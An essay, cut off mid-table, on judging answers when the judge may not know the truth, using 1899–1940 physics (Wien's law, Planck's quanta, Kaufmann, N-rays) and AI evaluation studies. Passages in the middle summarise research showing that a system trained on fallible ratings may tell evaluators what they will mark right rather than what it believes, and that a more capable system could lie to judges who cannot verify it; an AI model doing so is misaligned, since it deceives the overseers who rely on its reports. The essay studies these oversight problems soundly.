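# Judging Answers When the Judge Does Not Know the Truth: The Physics of 1899 and AI Systems That May Exceed Their Evaluators

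## What it means to judge an answer nobody can yet confirm

To evaluate an answer, people compare it with something else, such as an answer key, an experimental result, or expert opinion. The comparison is harder to trust when the evaluators may know less than the person or system they are evaluating. Scientists have always faced this difficulty with new theories, and it is now a practical problem for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who test systems on problems at the limit of the graders' competence.

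Suppose that in 1899 there is a question-answering machine that has read all the physics in print. A panel of leading physicists asks it how the heat radiation inside a closed, glowing oven divides its energy among the different wavelengths. The machine returns a formula and explains that matter absorbs and emits radiant energy only in separate portions, or quanta. Each portion has energy E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant of nature. Physicists came to accept this within a generation, but the panel's textbooks treat energy as something that can change by any amount, however small, so the panel would probably mark the answer wrong.

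Suppose a second machine answers that the ether, the medium that physicists of the time believed filled all space, adds a little energy to the radiation at certain wavelengths, too little for any instrument to detect. This answer also contradicts the textbooks, and it is false. The panel marks both machines' answers wrong and has no way to tell which one later evidence will confirm.

People who want AI systems to do research have a similar worry. Such a system has to rate its own ideas, and Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that the only available stand-in for quality is consistency with existing science, measured for instance through simulated peer review. A genuinely new way of framing a problem would probably score badly.

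### What a score measures

The judge is the person, panel, program or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as right. Ground truth is what is actually true, whether or not anyone knows it. A reference answer is the answer a test treats as correct, and the answer key is the full set of reference answers. A label is a verdict or answer that a person or model has attached to an example for training or grading. In the thought experiment, the panel is the judge, the textbooks supply the reference answer, "wrong" is the label, and nobody in the room knows the ground truth.

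Machine-learning researchers often use "ground truth" differently, to mean the dataset of answers they use to train and test systems. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object that such datasets result from a series of human decisions, any of which could have been different. One of their cases is a widely used dataset that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide. It labels mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and doesn't record which ones they were. This is a sensible precaution for people deciding what to eat, but a system tested against these labels could correctly call one of those mushrooms edible and be marked wrong.

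A test score measures agreement with the judge, and it measures accuracy only to the extent that the judge is right. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, examines this problem in software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow. Doctors use the proportion of these cells to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Specialists disagree about borderline cells, and if a dataset's makers settle those disagreements by majority vote, the dataset no longer shows them. A program that then scores 94% has agreed with those specialists' majority 94% of the time, but it may have been right about the cells more or less often than that.

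A judge's score can differ widely from the accuracy of the answers. Suppose a judge holds true beliefs on 80 of 100 questions and marks an answer right whenever it matches those beliefs. A system that repeats the judge's beliefs scores 100, though 20 of its answers are false. A system that answers every question correctly scores 80. A system that shares all 20 of the judge's errors and adds 20 of its own also scores 80, though only 60 of its answers are true. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that the score can also change when evaluators replace the judge and leave the answers untouched.

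Today the judge is often a language model itself. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about medical images, bases every result on the verdicts of one such model, which compares each response with a stored "gold" answer. On 200 free-form responses, this judge agreed with a human annotator 96.5% of the time. However, the annotator was one of the paper's authors and had no medical expertise, and no clinician reviewed the labels. The agreement is therefore decent evidence that the model applies the answer key much as a person would, but it is no evidence that the key is right about the patients. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, would have evaluators explain how their definition of correctness relates to "any ground truth which exists", which allows for cases where there is none.

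### Four outcomes, of which the judge sees two

An answer is true or false, and the judge marks it right or wrong. That gives four outcomes.

| | Judge marks it right | Judge marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is true** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Answer is false** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The panel wrongly rejects the machine's answer on quanta and correctly rejects its answer on the ether, but to the panel both are disagreements between the machine and the textbooks. Nor can the panel tell which of the answers that agree with the textbooks are false. The judge can see an answer's column in the table, which is the verdict, but not its row, which is whether the answer is true. If it could see the row, it would not need to judge. *What Lies Beyond Perception* states the general limit that evaluators can certify no more than the distinctions they can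 draw.

Medical regulators have dealt with this table for a long time, because makers of a new diagnostic test often have only an older, fallible test to compare it with. The two tests will disagree a good deal whether the new one is better than the old one or is bad. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) states that there is "no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation". The agency therefore tells manufacturers to report such a comparison as percent agreement, even though the arithmetic is the same as for accuracy, and to use the terms for accuracy only when the comparison is with a proper reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing whether the patient has the condition.

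When two tests disagree, one natural remedy is to send those cases to a third party. The FDA warns against using the outcome to revise the figures, since the tests can also agree and both be wrong, and nobody has checked the cases where they agreed. Similarly, in grading, a review of rejected answers can uncover false rejections but not false acceptances, because it leaves out the accepted answers. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the model.

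Statisticians can do better if they know how fallible the judge is. Write *p* for the share of a system's answers that are true, *r* for the share of true answers that the judge wrongly rejects, and *f* for the share of false answers that it wrongly accepts. The score *s* is then

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f, so that p = (s − f) / (1 − r − f).

With *r* at 10% and *f* at 20%, a score of 76% corresponds to a true accuracy of 80%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes similar corrections for medical tests and their two requirements: error rates for the reference standard from earlier studies, and errors in the new test that are unrelated to the standard's errors among patients with the same true condition. The panel of 1899 cannot supply the error rates. It may know how often it misgrades examination papers, but it cannot know how often it would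 reject a true answer of a kind it has never seen. For answers like the quantum one, *r* might be close to 100%.

### Knowing the answer, checking it, and being able to do neither

Judging an answer is easiest when the judge already knows the correct one. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports on TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with verifiable answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The best AI agent, GPT-6-Astra, reached the correct final answer 98% of the time. Although the problems are hard, grading them is easy because the answers can be checked against a key, so the score is close to a measure of accuracy, apart from any errors in the key.

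Often the judge does not know the answer but can check it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a fact latent for someone who cannot observe it directly, and give Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It stayed latent until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Galle did not need to know the answer beforehand, and nobody needed to follow the calculation to accept what the telescope showed. Much computer code can be checked in this way, by running it. The essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* links AI's rapid progress in coding and mathematics to the speed of such checks.

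Checking an answer takes time or money, though, and a judge without enough of either is no better off than one who has no way to check. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) models a supervisor with a fixed budget for verification. Its example is a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay, which may or may not exist. If finding out would exceed the budget, the supervisor sees only a fluent answer, so a true summary and an invented one earn the same reward. In this model, no amount of training on such rewards can teach a system to answer when the study exists and abstain when it does not. The result would not apply to a supervisor with enough time or money to check.

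For some questions, the judge neither knows the answer nor can check it yet. The essay on RLVR gives an ancient example. Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, and his critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift slightly over the year. They were right about what the theory implied, so astronomers could describe a test of it, but nobody succeeded in measuring the shift until 1838.

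*Truthful AI* (2021) describes two unattractive options for judging a system that understands a topic better than its evaluators. If judges penalise claims they cannot verify, users lose the benefit of the system's better understanding. If judges assume those claims are correct, the system can lie freely. In 2021 the paper could treat this as a problem for later, on the ground that a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions. That ground is now weaker. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (2026) tries to avoid the dilemma by redefining correctness. It counts an answer as correct if other models, set to attack it, fail to produce a specific claim of error that the judge can verify. A judge can observe whether an answer meets this standard, but a false answer will also pass if none of the critics finds the flaw.

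Judges can sometimes test one part of an answer but not another. The panel of 1899 could compare the machine's formula with measurements of real ovens, but it had no comparable test for the claim about quanta that came with the formula.

### How a judge's mistakes reach a language model

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Then people or other models rate its answers, and the developers adjust it again to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. When people do the rating, this step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the check can replace the rating. Finally, the developers grade the model on tests.

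The judge can make mistakes when rating and again when grading. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and gave it good marks, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Better cameras might have helped those raters, but not someone who can see every line of a mathematical proof and lacks the competence to say whether it is correct.

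Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result about such feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern a system can learn, then any system capable enough to earn the best possible ratings will give the answers the evaluator would mark right, even where the system believes something else. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would err on other questions, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator, because imitation and honesty earned the same reward. The proof concerns idealised systems and assumes that evaluator and system describe the world with the same set of variables, an assumption that a panel of physicists without the concept of a quantum would not meet.

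Suppose the panel of 1899 trains the machine as well as grading it. Each time the machine mentions quanta, the panel gives it a lower rating. After enough rounds, the machine answers that energy is continuous, and it gets high marks on the final examination set by the same panel. The examination cannot reveal the error because the examiners taught it to the machine. Högberg and colleagues mention the general conundrum that developers use human-made labels to train and test systems they hope will surpass humans.

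### Five views

There are five views on how a judge should proceed. The first is that the best current knowledge should decide, so an answer that contradicts it counts as wrong until the evidence changes. The second is that a judge can check an answer without already knowing it, as Galle did with his telescope. The third is to rely on agreement, because sources whose errors are independent are unlikely to reach the same false answer. The fourth is to let later results decide, and meanwhile to trust a system according to its record on questions that have since been answered. The fifth is that some right answers are beyond any judge's ability to recognise in their own time.

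## The physics of 1899 and what settled its open questions

The panel of 1899 would have had a reference answer to its question about the glowing oven: the formula for the spectrum of heat radiation that the German physicist Wilhelm Wien had published in 1896. Most specialists trusted the formula, but it was wrong, though only at wavelengths that hardly anyone had measured. Its history and that of several other claims from the same years show how well competent judges did at the limit of their knowledge and how long they took to correct their mistakes.

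### What leading physicists believed

In July 1894 Albert Michelson, head professor of physics at the University of Chicago, gave an address that later writers have often quoted as an example of complacency. But the quoted passage, in *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, opens with a warning that it is never safe to say physics has no more marvels in store. Michelson then thought it probable that physicists had firmly established "most of the grand underlying principles", and he expected further advances to come mainly from applying them rigorously. He cited an unnamed "eminent physicist" who expected the future truths of physics to be found in the sixth place of decimals.

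Michelson was less guarded in a 1903 book that grew out of lectures he gave in the spring of 1899. He wrote that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws, and he called the possibility of anything supplanting them "exceedingly remote". He did expect surprises, because he thought most laws have apparent exceptions that turn up when experimenters push their measurements to extremes. His examples included Neptune and argon, a new element that Lord Rayleigh found in the air after noticing small unexplained differences in the weight of nitrogen. In such cases the exception led to a new fact and left the old law intact. Michelson was right that discoveries would come from extreme measurements, but about eighteen months after his lectures, one such measurement overturned a law.

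Lord Kelvin, then 75 and the best-known physicist in Britain, spoke in London in April 1900 about two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. Writers have misreported this lecture even more than Michelson's. In *Kelvin's clouds*, Passon (2021) checked thirteen accounts of it in textbooks and popular books and found mistakes in all of them. The famous remark that there is "nothing new to be discovered in physics" appears nowhere in Kelvin's writings.

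The first cloud was the question of how the Earth can move through the ether. In 1887, Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion by comparing the speed of light in different directions, but found no difference. Kelvin knew of the proposal that moving objects shrink just enough to hide the effect, but he still called the cloud "very dense". According to *Twentieth-Century Physics*, a textbook chapter on the period, no physicist at the time thought the experiment refuted the ether, and some thought it might confirm their own version of ether theory.

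The second cloud was the equipartition theorem, which assigns the same average energy, kT/2, to each independent way a system can move, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The theorem predicted the wrong heat capacities for some gases, and the many lines in gas spectra suggested that molecules could vibrate in far more ways than it could accommodate. Kelvin's assistant shuffled numbered cards to simulate thousands of molecular collisions, and Kelvin concluded that physicists should perhaps abandon the theorem.

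Kelvin chose the right problems. Relativity later resolved the first cloud and quantum theory the second. But he knew only where the theory was weak, not which repair was correct, and he would probably have rejected both repairs that worked. Passon notes that by 1900 colleagues regarded him as the last prominent defender of the view that all physics reduces to mechanics, while a rising school hoped to base everything on electromagnetism. A real panel would therefore have argued about foundations, though hardly anyone on it would have doubted that energy varies continuously.

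### The crisis that came later

Many textbooks add a third problem to the physics of 1899, the "ultraviolet catastrophe." In their account, established physics predicted that a hot oven would hold infinite energy, because the energy at ever higher frequencies adds up without limit, and Max Planck invented the quantum to resolve the resulting crisis.

Physics World's *Max Planck*, an essay for the centenary of the quantum, calls this a myth. Rayleigh applied equipartition to radiation only in June 1900. According to *The Ultraviolet myth* (Bomark, 2024), he asked in a two-page note whether the theorem might describe long wavelengths better than Wien's law did, and he proposed a formula with a factor that kept the energy at short wavelengths finite. Rayleigh and James Jeans presented the version without that factor in 1905, and Paul Ehrenfest coined the name "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911.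 Nauenberg (2016) concludes that Planck was apparently unaware of the problem when he made his discovery.

The myth still turns up in arguments about AI. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) argues that language models cannot make the kind of leap Planck made, because their errors never have consequences serious enough to force them to revise their assumptions. Its main example is Planck's supposed refusal to accept an infinite energy. The history does not support the paper's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is right.

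In 1899, specialists in heat radiation did not think their field was in trouble. Planck derived Wien's law from the theory of electromagnetism and heat that year, and he told the German Physical Society that the law was necessarily true.

### How two radiation laws could look the same

Wien's law and the one that replaced it both give the energy density *u* of radiation of frequency ν inside an oven at temperature T. In modern notation, with x = hν/kT and c for the speed of light, they are

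Wien: u = (8πhν³/c³) · e^(−x)

Planck: u = (8πhν³/c³) / (e^x − 1)

Dividing the first by the second leaves

Wien / Planck = 1 − e^(−x).

When x is large, the two laws give almost the same values. At x = 5, Wien's law is 0.7% too low, a difference that was hard to detect in the 1890s. It is 37% too low at x = 1 and about 90% too low at x = 0.1. In an oven at 1,500 kelvin (about 1,230 °C), these values of x correspond to wavelengths of roughly 2, 10 and 100 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Visible light has wavelengths below 1 micrometre.

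A hot oven also shines most strongly near x = 5, so its spectrum was easiest to measure where the laws agreed. Nobody knew h and k in advance, so experimenters chose the constants in Wien's formula to fit their readings, and this fitting hid part of any small discrepancy.

The best instruments belonged to the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the German standards laboratory in Berlin. Hoffmann (2000), in *On the Experimental Context of Planck's Foundation of Quantum Theory*, traces its radiation research to the gas and electric lighting industries' need for a reliable unit of brightness. Otto Lummer and his colleagues built an electrically heated porcelain tube whose opening emitted nearly ideal oven radiation at up to about 1,500 °C. They measured the radiation with a bolometer, a blackened strip of platinum whose electrical resistance changes as it warms. Their most sensitive bolometer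 responded to a temperature change of a ten-millionth of a degree.

In February 1899 Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim reported measurements at wavelengths up to 6 micrometres and oven temperatures from 800 to 1,400 °C. Over that temperature range, Wien's law is at most 1.4% too low at 2 micrometres but between 11% and 24% too low at 6. The readings showed some hints of a deviation from the law. By November they were calling the discrepancies systematic, but they wanted measurements at higher temperatures and longer wavelengths before reaching a final decision.

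At a fixed wavelength λ, Wien's law makes the intensity vary with temperature as e^(−b/λT), where b should be the same at every wavelength. Lummer and Pringsheim tested this and had to raise b step by step from 13,900 at 1.2 micrometres to 16,400 at 5 micrometres. Planck's law explains the drift. If Planck's law is true, anyone who fits Wien's law to readings near a given x, where x = b/λT, will get a b that is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − e^(−x)). At 5 micrometres and about 1,170 °C, x is 2, so the fit would give about 16,600 instead of the modern value of 14,388.

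A careful judge in 1899 still had reasons to side with Wien. Friedrich Paschen in Hannover, the other leading experimenter in the field, had measured with similar precision and found good agreement with the law. Hermann Beckmann, working under Heinrich Rubens in Berlin, had found contrary evidence in 1898, when he measured much longer waves and needed a b of 26,000. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rubens, Heinrich (Henri Leopold)*, Rubens tried to save the law by attributing the difference to experimental error. Beckmann's number looked at the time like the poor result of a difficult experiment, though in hindsight it is a strong sign that the law fails.

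### The measurements of 1900

Rubens returned to the problem in 1900 with Ferdinand Kurlbaum. Some crystals reflect strongly only in a narrow band of infrared wavelengths, so radiation reflected off several in a row consists almost entirely of that band. Using rock salt, they isolated waves of about 51 micrometres. Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901), in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies*, used up to six reflecting surfaces and varied the source's temperature from that of liquid air to 1,500 °C. As the temperature rises over that range, x falls from about 3.3 to 0.16, so Wien's shortfall grows from 4% to 85%.

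They compared their readings with several formulas, after scaling each to match the observed value at 1,000 °C. The table gives the measuring instrument's deflection in millimetres for the rock-salt rays. Negative values mean the source was colder than the apparatus.

| | −188 °C | 250 °C | 1,500 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | −20.6 | 31.0 | 196.8 |
| Wien | −107.5 | 63.5 | 147.5 |
| Rayleigh | −19 | 28.5 | 202 |
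| Lummer and Jahnke | −24.5 | 31 | 198 |
| Planck | −21.9 | 30.4 | 200 |

Wien's formula fails badly at both ends. On the same scale, it allows no deflection greater than 194 millimetres however hot the source becomes, but the measured deflection had already reached 194 at 1,474 °C. Lummer and Pringsheim had ruled out Rayleigh's formula at short wavelengths. That left Planck's formula and one by Lummer and Eugen Jahnke, which had two exponents they had adjusted to fit the data. Both fitted the observations excellently, and Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred Planck's "on account of its simplicity". The measurements were enough to reject Wien's formula, but choosing its successor also required a judgement about what makes a formula good.

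Opinion changed quickly. Rubens told Planck about the results during a visit on 7 October, and Planck worked out his new formula that evening. On 19 October, in *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum*, Planck (1900) withdrew his earlier claim that Wien's law was necessarily true. He now accepted that it was only a limiting case, much as Newtonian mechanics later proved to be for slow-moving bodies. He had found the replacement by constructing what he called "completely arbitrary expressions for the entropy" and picking the simplest one that worked. Paschen had already written to him that he too had found deviations from Wien's law. Lummer and Pringsheim noted in *Kritisches zur schwarzen Strahlung* that Paschen, in his newest publication, had taken back his earlier report of close agreement with the law.

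Planck's 1899 derivation had given the panel a second reason to trust Wien's law, but it was a weak one. Planck already accepted the law and wanted to put it on a firmer foundation, and he chose an expression for the entropy from which it followed.

### A correct formula that nobody quite understood

In December 1900 Planck derived his formula. He pictured a large number N of tiny electrical oscillators, all of frequency ν, which share a fixed amount of energy. To count the ways of sharing it, he divided the energy into P equal portions of size ε. Ten oscillators with 100 portions, for example, could hold 7, 38, 11, 0, 9, 2, 20, 4, 4 and 5 of them. The number of possible arrangements is

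W = (N + P − 1)! / ((N − 1)! P!).

The entropy, a measure of disorder, is k ln W. Temperature depends on how fast the entropy rises as the oscillators gain energy, and working this out gives each oscillator an average energy of

U = ε / (e^(ε/kT) − 1).

An earlier result of Wien's requires ε to be proportional to ν, so ε = hν. Multiplying U by 8πν²/c³, a factor from electromagnetic theory, gives Planck's law. If the portions could be arbitrarily small, U would become kT, the value equipartition predicts for an oscillator. Planck's law therefore differs from the classical result only because ε stays above zero.

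From his derivation and the radiation measurements, Planck also calculated the charge of the electron as 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, a number that others could check. Franz Richarz had earlier found 1.29 in the same units, and J. J. Thomson had recently found 6.5. A grader who used Thomson's value as the answer key would have marked Planck's result 28% too low. The modern value is 4.80, so Planck's was between 2 and 3% too low. He argued that his figure was much better than any earlier determination and asked for more direct tests of it. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger supplied one in 1908, when they counted individual particles from radium and got 4.65.

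Physicists soon accepted the radiation law and paid little attention to the quanta in its derivation. Planck later described the quanta as "a purely formal assumption" that he had not thought much about, and between 1901 and 1906 he published nothing on the subject. Physics World reports that in those first years nobody thought his results conflicted with the foundations of classical physics. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that Planck did not mean to restrict the energy of an oscillator to whole numbers of quanta, though other historians dispute this.

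In *Exploring the Limits of Classical Physics*, from the same collection as Hoffmann's paper, Büttner, Renn and Schemmel (2000) argue that nobody in 1900 could have settled whether Planck's law broke with classical physics, because physicists had not yet worked out what classical physics predicted for heat radiation. They did so over the next decade, largely by connecting the law with other parts of physics. The contradiction became clear only then, so on this account the crisis came after the discovery. Einstein's 1907 quantum theory of heat capacities did much to attract interest because it dealt with the familiar problem behind Kelvin's second cloud. Even so, Wróblewski (2010), in *Physics 1909*, found from papers published that year that very few physicists were interested in quanta or relativity. General recognition that the foundations needed revision dates from the first Solvay conference,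 a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels in 1911.

### Kaufmann's electrons

Relativity had a different problem. Einstein published the theory in 1905, and the following year the best available experiment counted against it.

Walter Kaufmann had been measuring how the mass of an electron changes with its speed. He sent fast electrons from a speck of radium through an electric and a magnetic field. The two fields deflected the electrons in perpendicular directions, so that electrons of different speeds drew a curve on a photographic plate. Several theories predicted the shape of that curve. Max Abraham treated the electron as a rigid sphere. Hendrik Lorentz, the leading theorist of the day, assumed that it contracts in the direction of motion, which gave the same formula as Einstein's theory. At 90% of the speed of light, the mass should be 2.29 times its rest value according to Lorentz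 and Einstein, and 1.82 times according to Abraham. At half the speed of light, the two predictions differ by only 3%.

Kaufmann concluded that his results refuted both Lorentz's theory and Einstein's. In March 1906 Lorentz wrote to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré that the measurements contradicted his own hypothesis and that he would have to abandon it.

Planck instead went back to the readings. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kaufmann, Walter (or Walther)*, he tentatively concluded from his own calculations that neither theory matched the data closely, and that a different interpretation might strengthen the case for Lorentz's. When Planck presented this work to a meeting of German scientists, the theorist Arnold Sommerfeld joked that people under forty would favour the electromagnetic view behind Abraham's theory and people over forty would favour relativity.

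Einstein conceded that the data seemed to favour his rivals. But in a 1907 review article, quoted in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he gave their theories "a rather small probability", because their assumptions about the electron had no support from theories covering a wider range of phenomena. In effect, he weighed one experiment against everything else that relativity explained. The argument was reasonable and led to the right answer, but it was risky, because Abraham's supporters, who hoped to explain all of physics by electromagnetism, could have made much the same case for ignoring an unfavourable result.

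Alfred Bucherer had his own theory of the electron, one of the two that Einstein thought improbable. He designed a new experiment in which crossed electric and magnetic fields let through only electrons of a chosen speed. Bucherer (1908) wrote to Einstein that September that he had proved relativity beyond doubt. He said the result had astonished him because he had still trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began. His finding was more credible because it contradicted his own theory, and many physicists considered the question closed.

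The question should have stayed open after Bucherer's experiment. Other experimenters criticised his method almost at once, and better measurements followed between 1914 and 1916. In 1938 Charles Zahn and Arthur Spees examined this kind of apparatus and concluded that experiments like Bucherer's could not reliably tell the theories apart. Later physicists similarly concluded that Kaufmann's results showed that mass increases with speed, but not which formula it follows. The first direct measurement they considered precise enough was made in 1940. Lorentz had given up a correct formula because of Kaufmann's experiment, and other physicists had then accepted it because of Bucherer's, though neither experiment could settle the question.

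### The light quantum

In another 1905 paper, Einstein proposed that light itself behaves as if it consisted of separate quanta, each with energy hν. This was a much bolder claim than Planck's, because a century of experiments on interference, in which beams of light cancel or reinforce each other, had convinced physicists that light is a wave.

As Passon points out, Einstein's derivation relied on Wien's law, which is very accurate at high frequencies. Einstein used it to calculate the probability that all the radiation in a box of volume V₀ would happen to be in a smaller part V. For radiation of total energy E, the answer is

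(V/V₀)^(E/hν).

The probability that n independent gas particles in a volume V₀ are all in a part of it with volume V is (V/V₀)^n. For radiation of energy E and frequency ν that obeys Wien's law, the corresponding probability is (V/V₀)^(E/hν), so in this respect the radiation behaves like E/hν independent particles. Wien's law had failed in general, but within its range it was accurate enough to reveal something that the accepted wave theory could not explain.

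The proposal also predicted what happens when light knocks electrons out of a metal. If an electron absorbs one quantum and spends an amount of energy W in escaping, it leaves with at most

K = hν − W.

A graph of K against frequency should thus be a straight line whose slope is h for every metal. Brighter light should release more electrons but not faster ones. In 1905 the available measurements were too rough to test the predicted line.

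Eight years later, Planck, Rubens, Walther Nernst and Emil Warburg proposed Einstein for membership of the Prussian Academy of Sciences. They praised him highly in their letter and asked the Academy not to hold it against him that he had sometimes missed the target, as with his hypothesis of light quanta, because nobody can introduce new ideas without taking risks. Planck, with his formula, and Rubens, with the measurements behind it, had done more than almost anyone to bring the quantum into physics. All four men knew the subject very well and had every reason to be generous to Einstein, but they still rejected his hypothesis, which was correct.

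Robert Millikan of the University of Chicago spent years testing Einstein's equation, expecting it to fail. He scraped the metal surfaces clean inside a vacuum, because even a thin layer of oxide spoils the readings. In 1916 he published straight-line graphs whose slope agreed with Planck's h to within about half a percent. Yet he called the theory behind the equation "wholly untenable", and few of his colleagues disagreed. He had good reason to doubt it, because an equation can be correct even if the reasoning that led to it is wrong, and nobody could explain how separate quanta would produce interference.

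Opinion changed after 1923, when Arthur Compton reported on X-rays that he had scattered from graphite. According to wave theory, the scattered rays should have the same wavelength as the original ones. If a quantum instead bounces off an electron like one billiard ball off another, it loses energy, and its wavelength grows by

Δλ = (h/mc)(1 − cos θ),

where m is the mass of the electron and θ is the angle of scattering. The formula has no adjustable constants. At 90 degrees it gives a change of 0.024 ångströms, about 3% of the wavelength Compton was using, and he measured 0.022. Niels Bohr and two colleagues tried to avoid the conclusion in 1924 by suggesting that energy is conserved only on average. Within a year, two sets of experiments on individual collisions had ruled that out. A later edition of Millikan's own book *The electron, its isolation and measurement* includes an appendix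 on Compton's theory.

The Nobel committee treated Einstein much as Millikan had. In 1922 he received the 1921 physics prize for his services to theoretical physics, especially his discovery of the law of the photoelectric effect. The citation mentions neither light quanta nor relativity. The secretary of the Swedish Academy of Sciences told him that the award took no account of his theories of relativity and gravitation, whose value would be recognised once experiments confirmed them. Planck had already received the 1918 prize for discovering energy quanta, and Michelson the 1907 prize for his precision instruments and measurements. The committee's caution guarded against honouring a false theory, but it also meant that Einstein never received a prize for relativity.

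### Discoveries that were not there

The same physicists also had to deal with strange claims that were false, so these cases alone do not show that judges should be more welcoming to them.

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new form of radiation and named it N-rays after the city. He detected them by eye, as a slight brightening of a small spark or a faintly glowing screen in a dark room. He and others soon reported N-rays from the Sun, heated metals, and human nerves and muscles. Within a few years about a hundred scientists and doctors had written some 300 papers on them.

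N-rays fitted the expectations of the time better than light quanta did. After Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists found radioactivity and several other kinds of ray, so one more was no great surprise. Judges in 1903 who ranked new claims by how well they agreed with current physics would probably have placed N-rays above the light quantum.

Researchers at many good laboratories outside France, including Lummer and Rubens, could not find the rays. Lummer suggested that the brightening happened in the observer's eye, which is more sensitive to faint light at the edge of its field of view than at the centre. This was plausible, but Blondlot's supporters could reply that other people lacked the necessary practice.

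In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy to observe Blondlot's N-ray experiments. Blondlot showed him an instrument in which an aluminium prism supposedly spread the N-rays into a spectrum, and read out the positions of the lines. Wood secretly removed the prism in the darkness, and Blondlot continued to read out the same positions. Wood published his account in the journal *Nature* the same month, and interest in N-rays collapsed outside France. The French Academy of Sciences nevertheless gave Blondlot a major prize that December, officially for his work as a whole. Blondlot later declined a French magazine's proposal to test whether he could tell which of several sealed boxes contained a source of N-rays.

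Wood could expose the error in one evening, without a better theory of radiation, because the claim depended on what an observer reported seeing and he could change the apparatus without the observer's knowledge. Physicists could not settle the question of the light quantum as quickly. Compton's experiment required instruments for measuring X-ray wavelengths, and physicists learned to make such measurements only after 1912.

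Some false claims take longer to refute. In 1925 Dayton Miller, an experienced American experimenter, announced that he had repeated Michelson and Morley's experiment on Mount Wilson in California and detected a motion through the ether of about ten kilometres per second. The American Association for the Advancement of Science awarded him a prize for the work. Most physicists trusted relativity by then and assumed that something had gone wrong, but for decades nobody could say what. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed the records and traced the effect mainly to small differences in temperature around the apparatus. Miller's critics had been right, and they had used the same argument as Einstein in 1907, when he weighed a single contrary experiment against the wider success of his theory.

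In the following table, the years run from the publication of each claim to the evidence that settled it for most specialists.

| Claim | Verdict of the day | What settled it | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wien's law holds at all wavelengths (1896) | Widely accepted | Measurements at long wavelengths, 1900 | 4 |
| Energy comes in quanta (1900) | Formula accepted, quanta mostly ignored | Work on heat capacities and radiation, up to the Solvay conference of 1911 | 11 |
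| N-rays exist (1903) | Accepted by many in France, doubted elsewhere | Wood's removal of the prism, 1904 | 1 |
| Light consists of quanta (1905) | Rejected by nearly everyone | Compton's X-ray scattering, 1923, and collision experiments, 1925 | 18 to 20 |
| Electron measurements refute relativity (1906) | Accepted by Lorentz, resisted by Planck and Einstein | Newer electron measurements, 1908 to 1916; a sufficiently precise one in 1940 | 2 to 10, or 34 |
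| The Earth's motion through the ether is detectable (1925) | Honoured with a prize, doubted by most | Reanalysis of the records, 1955 | 30 |

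## The view that the best current knowledge should decide

Historians of physics write about the unorthodox claims that turned out to be right and a few famous failures such as N-rays, so their cases don't represent unorthodox claims in general. By 1775 the French Academy of Sciences had received so many designs for perpetual motion machines and methods of squaring the circle that it announced it would examine no more of them. Until 1882, nobody had proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, so for more than a century the Academy correctly rejected every such method without a proof that it was wrong.

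People who think current knowledge should decide have such cases in mind. They accept that a judge who follows this rule will sometimes reject a discovery like Planck's, but they argue that a judge who relaxes it will accept many more errors than discoveries.

### Why most surprising claims fail

The argument rests on Bayes' rule, a formula for working out how likely a claim is to be true after it has passed a test. The answer depends on how good the test is and on the base rate, meaning the share of such claims that are true to begin with. Suppose that 0.5% of the claims that contradict settled knowledge are right, and that a careful review passes 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The chance that a claim is right, given that it passed, is

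(0.005 × 0.80) / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.07.

Such a claim is probably false even after a favourable review. The result is very different if the answers come from a source that is right half the time. The table shows what happens when 100,000 answers of each kind go through the same review.

| | 0.5% of answers are right | 50% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 400 | 40,000 |
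| Wrong answers that pass | 4,975 | 2,500 |
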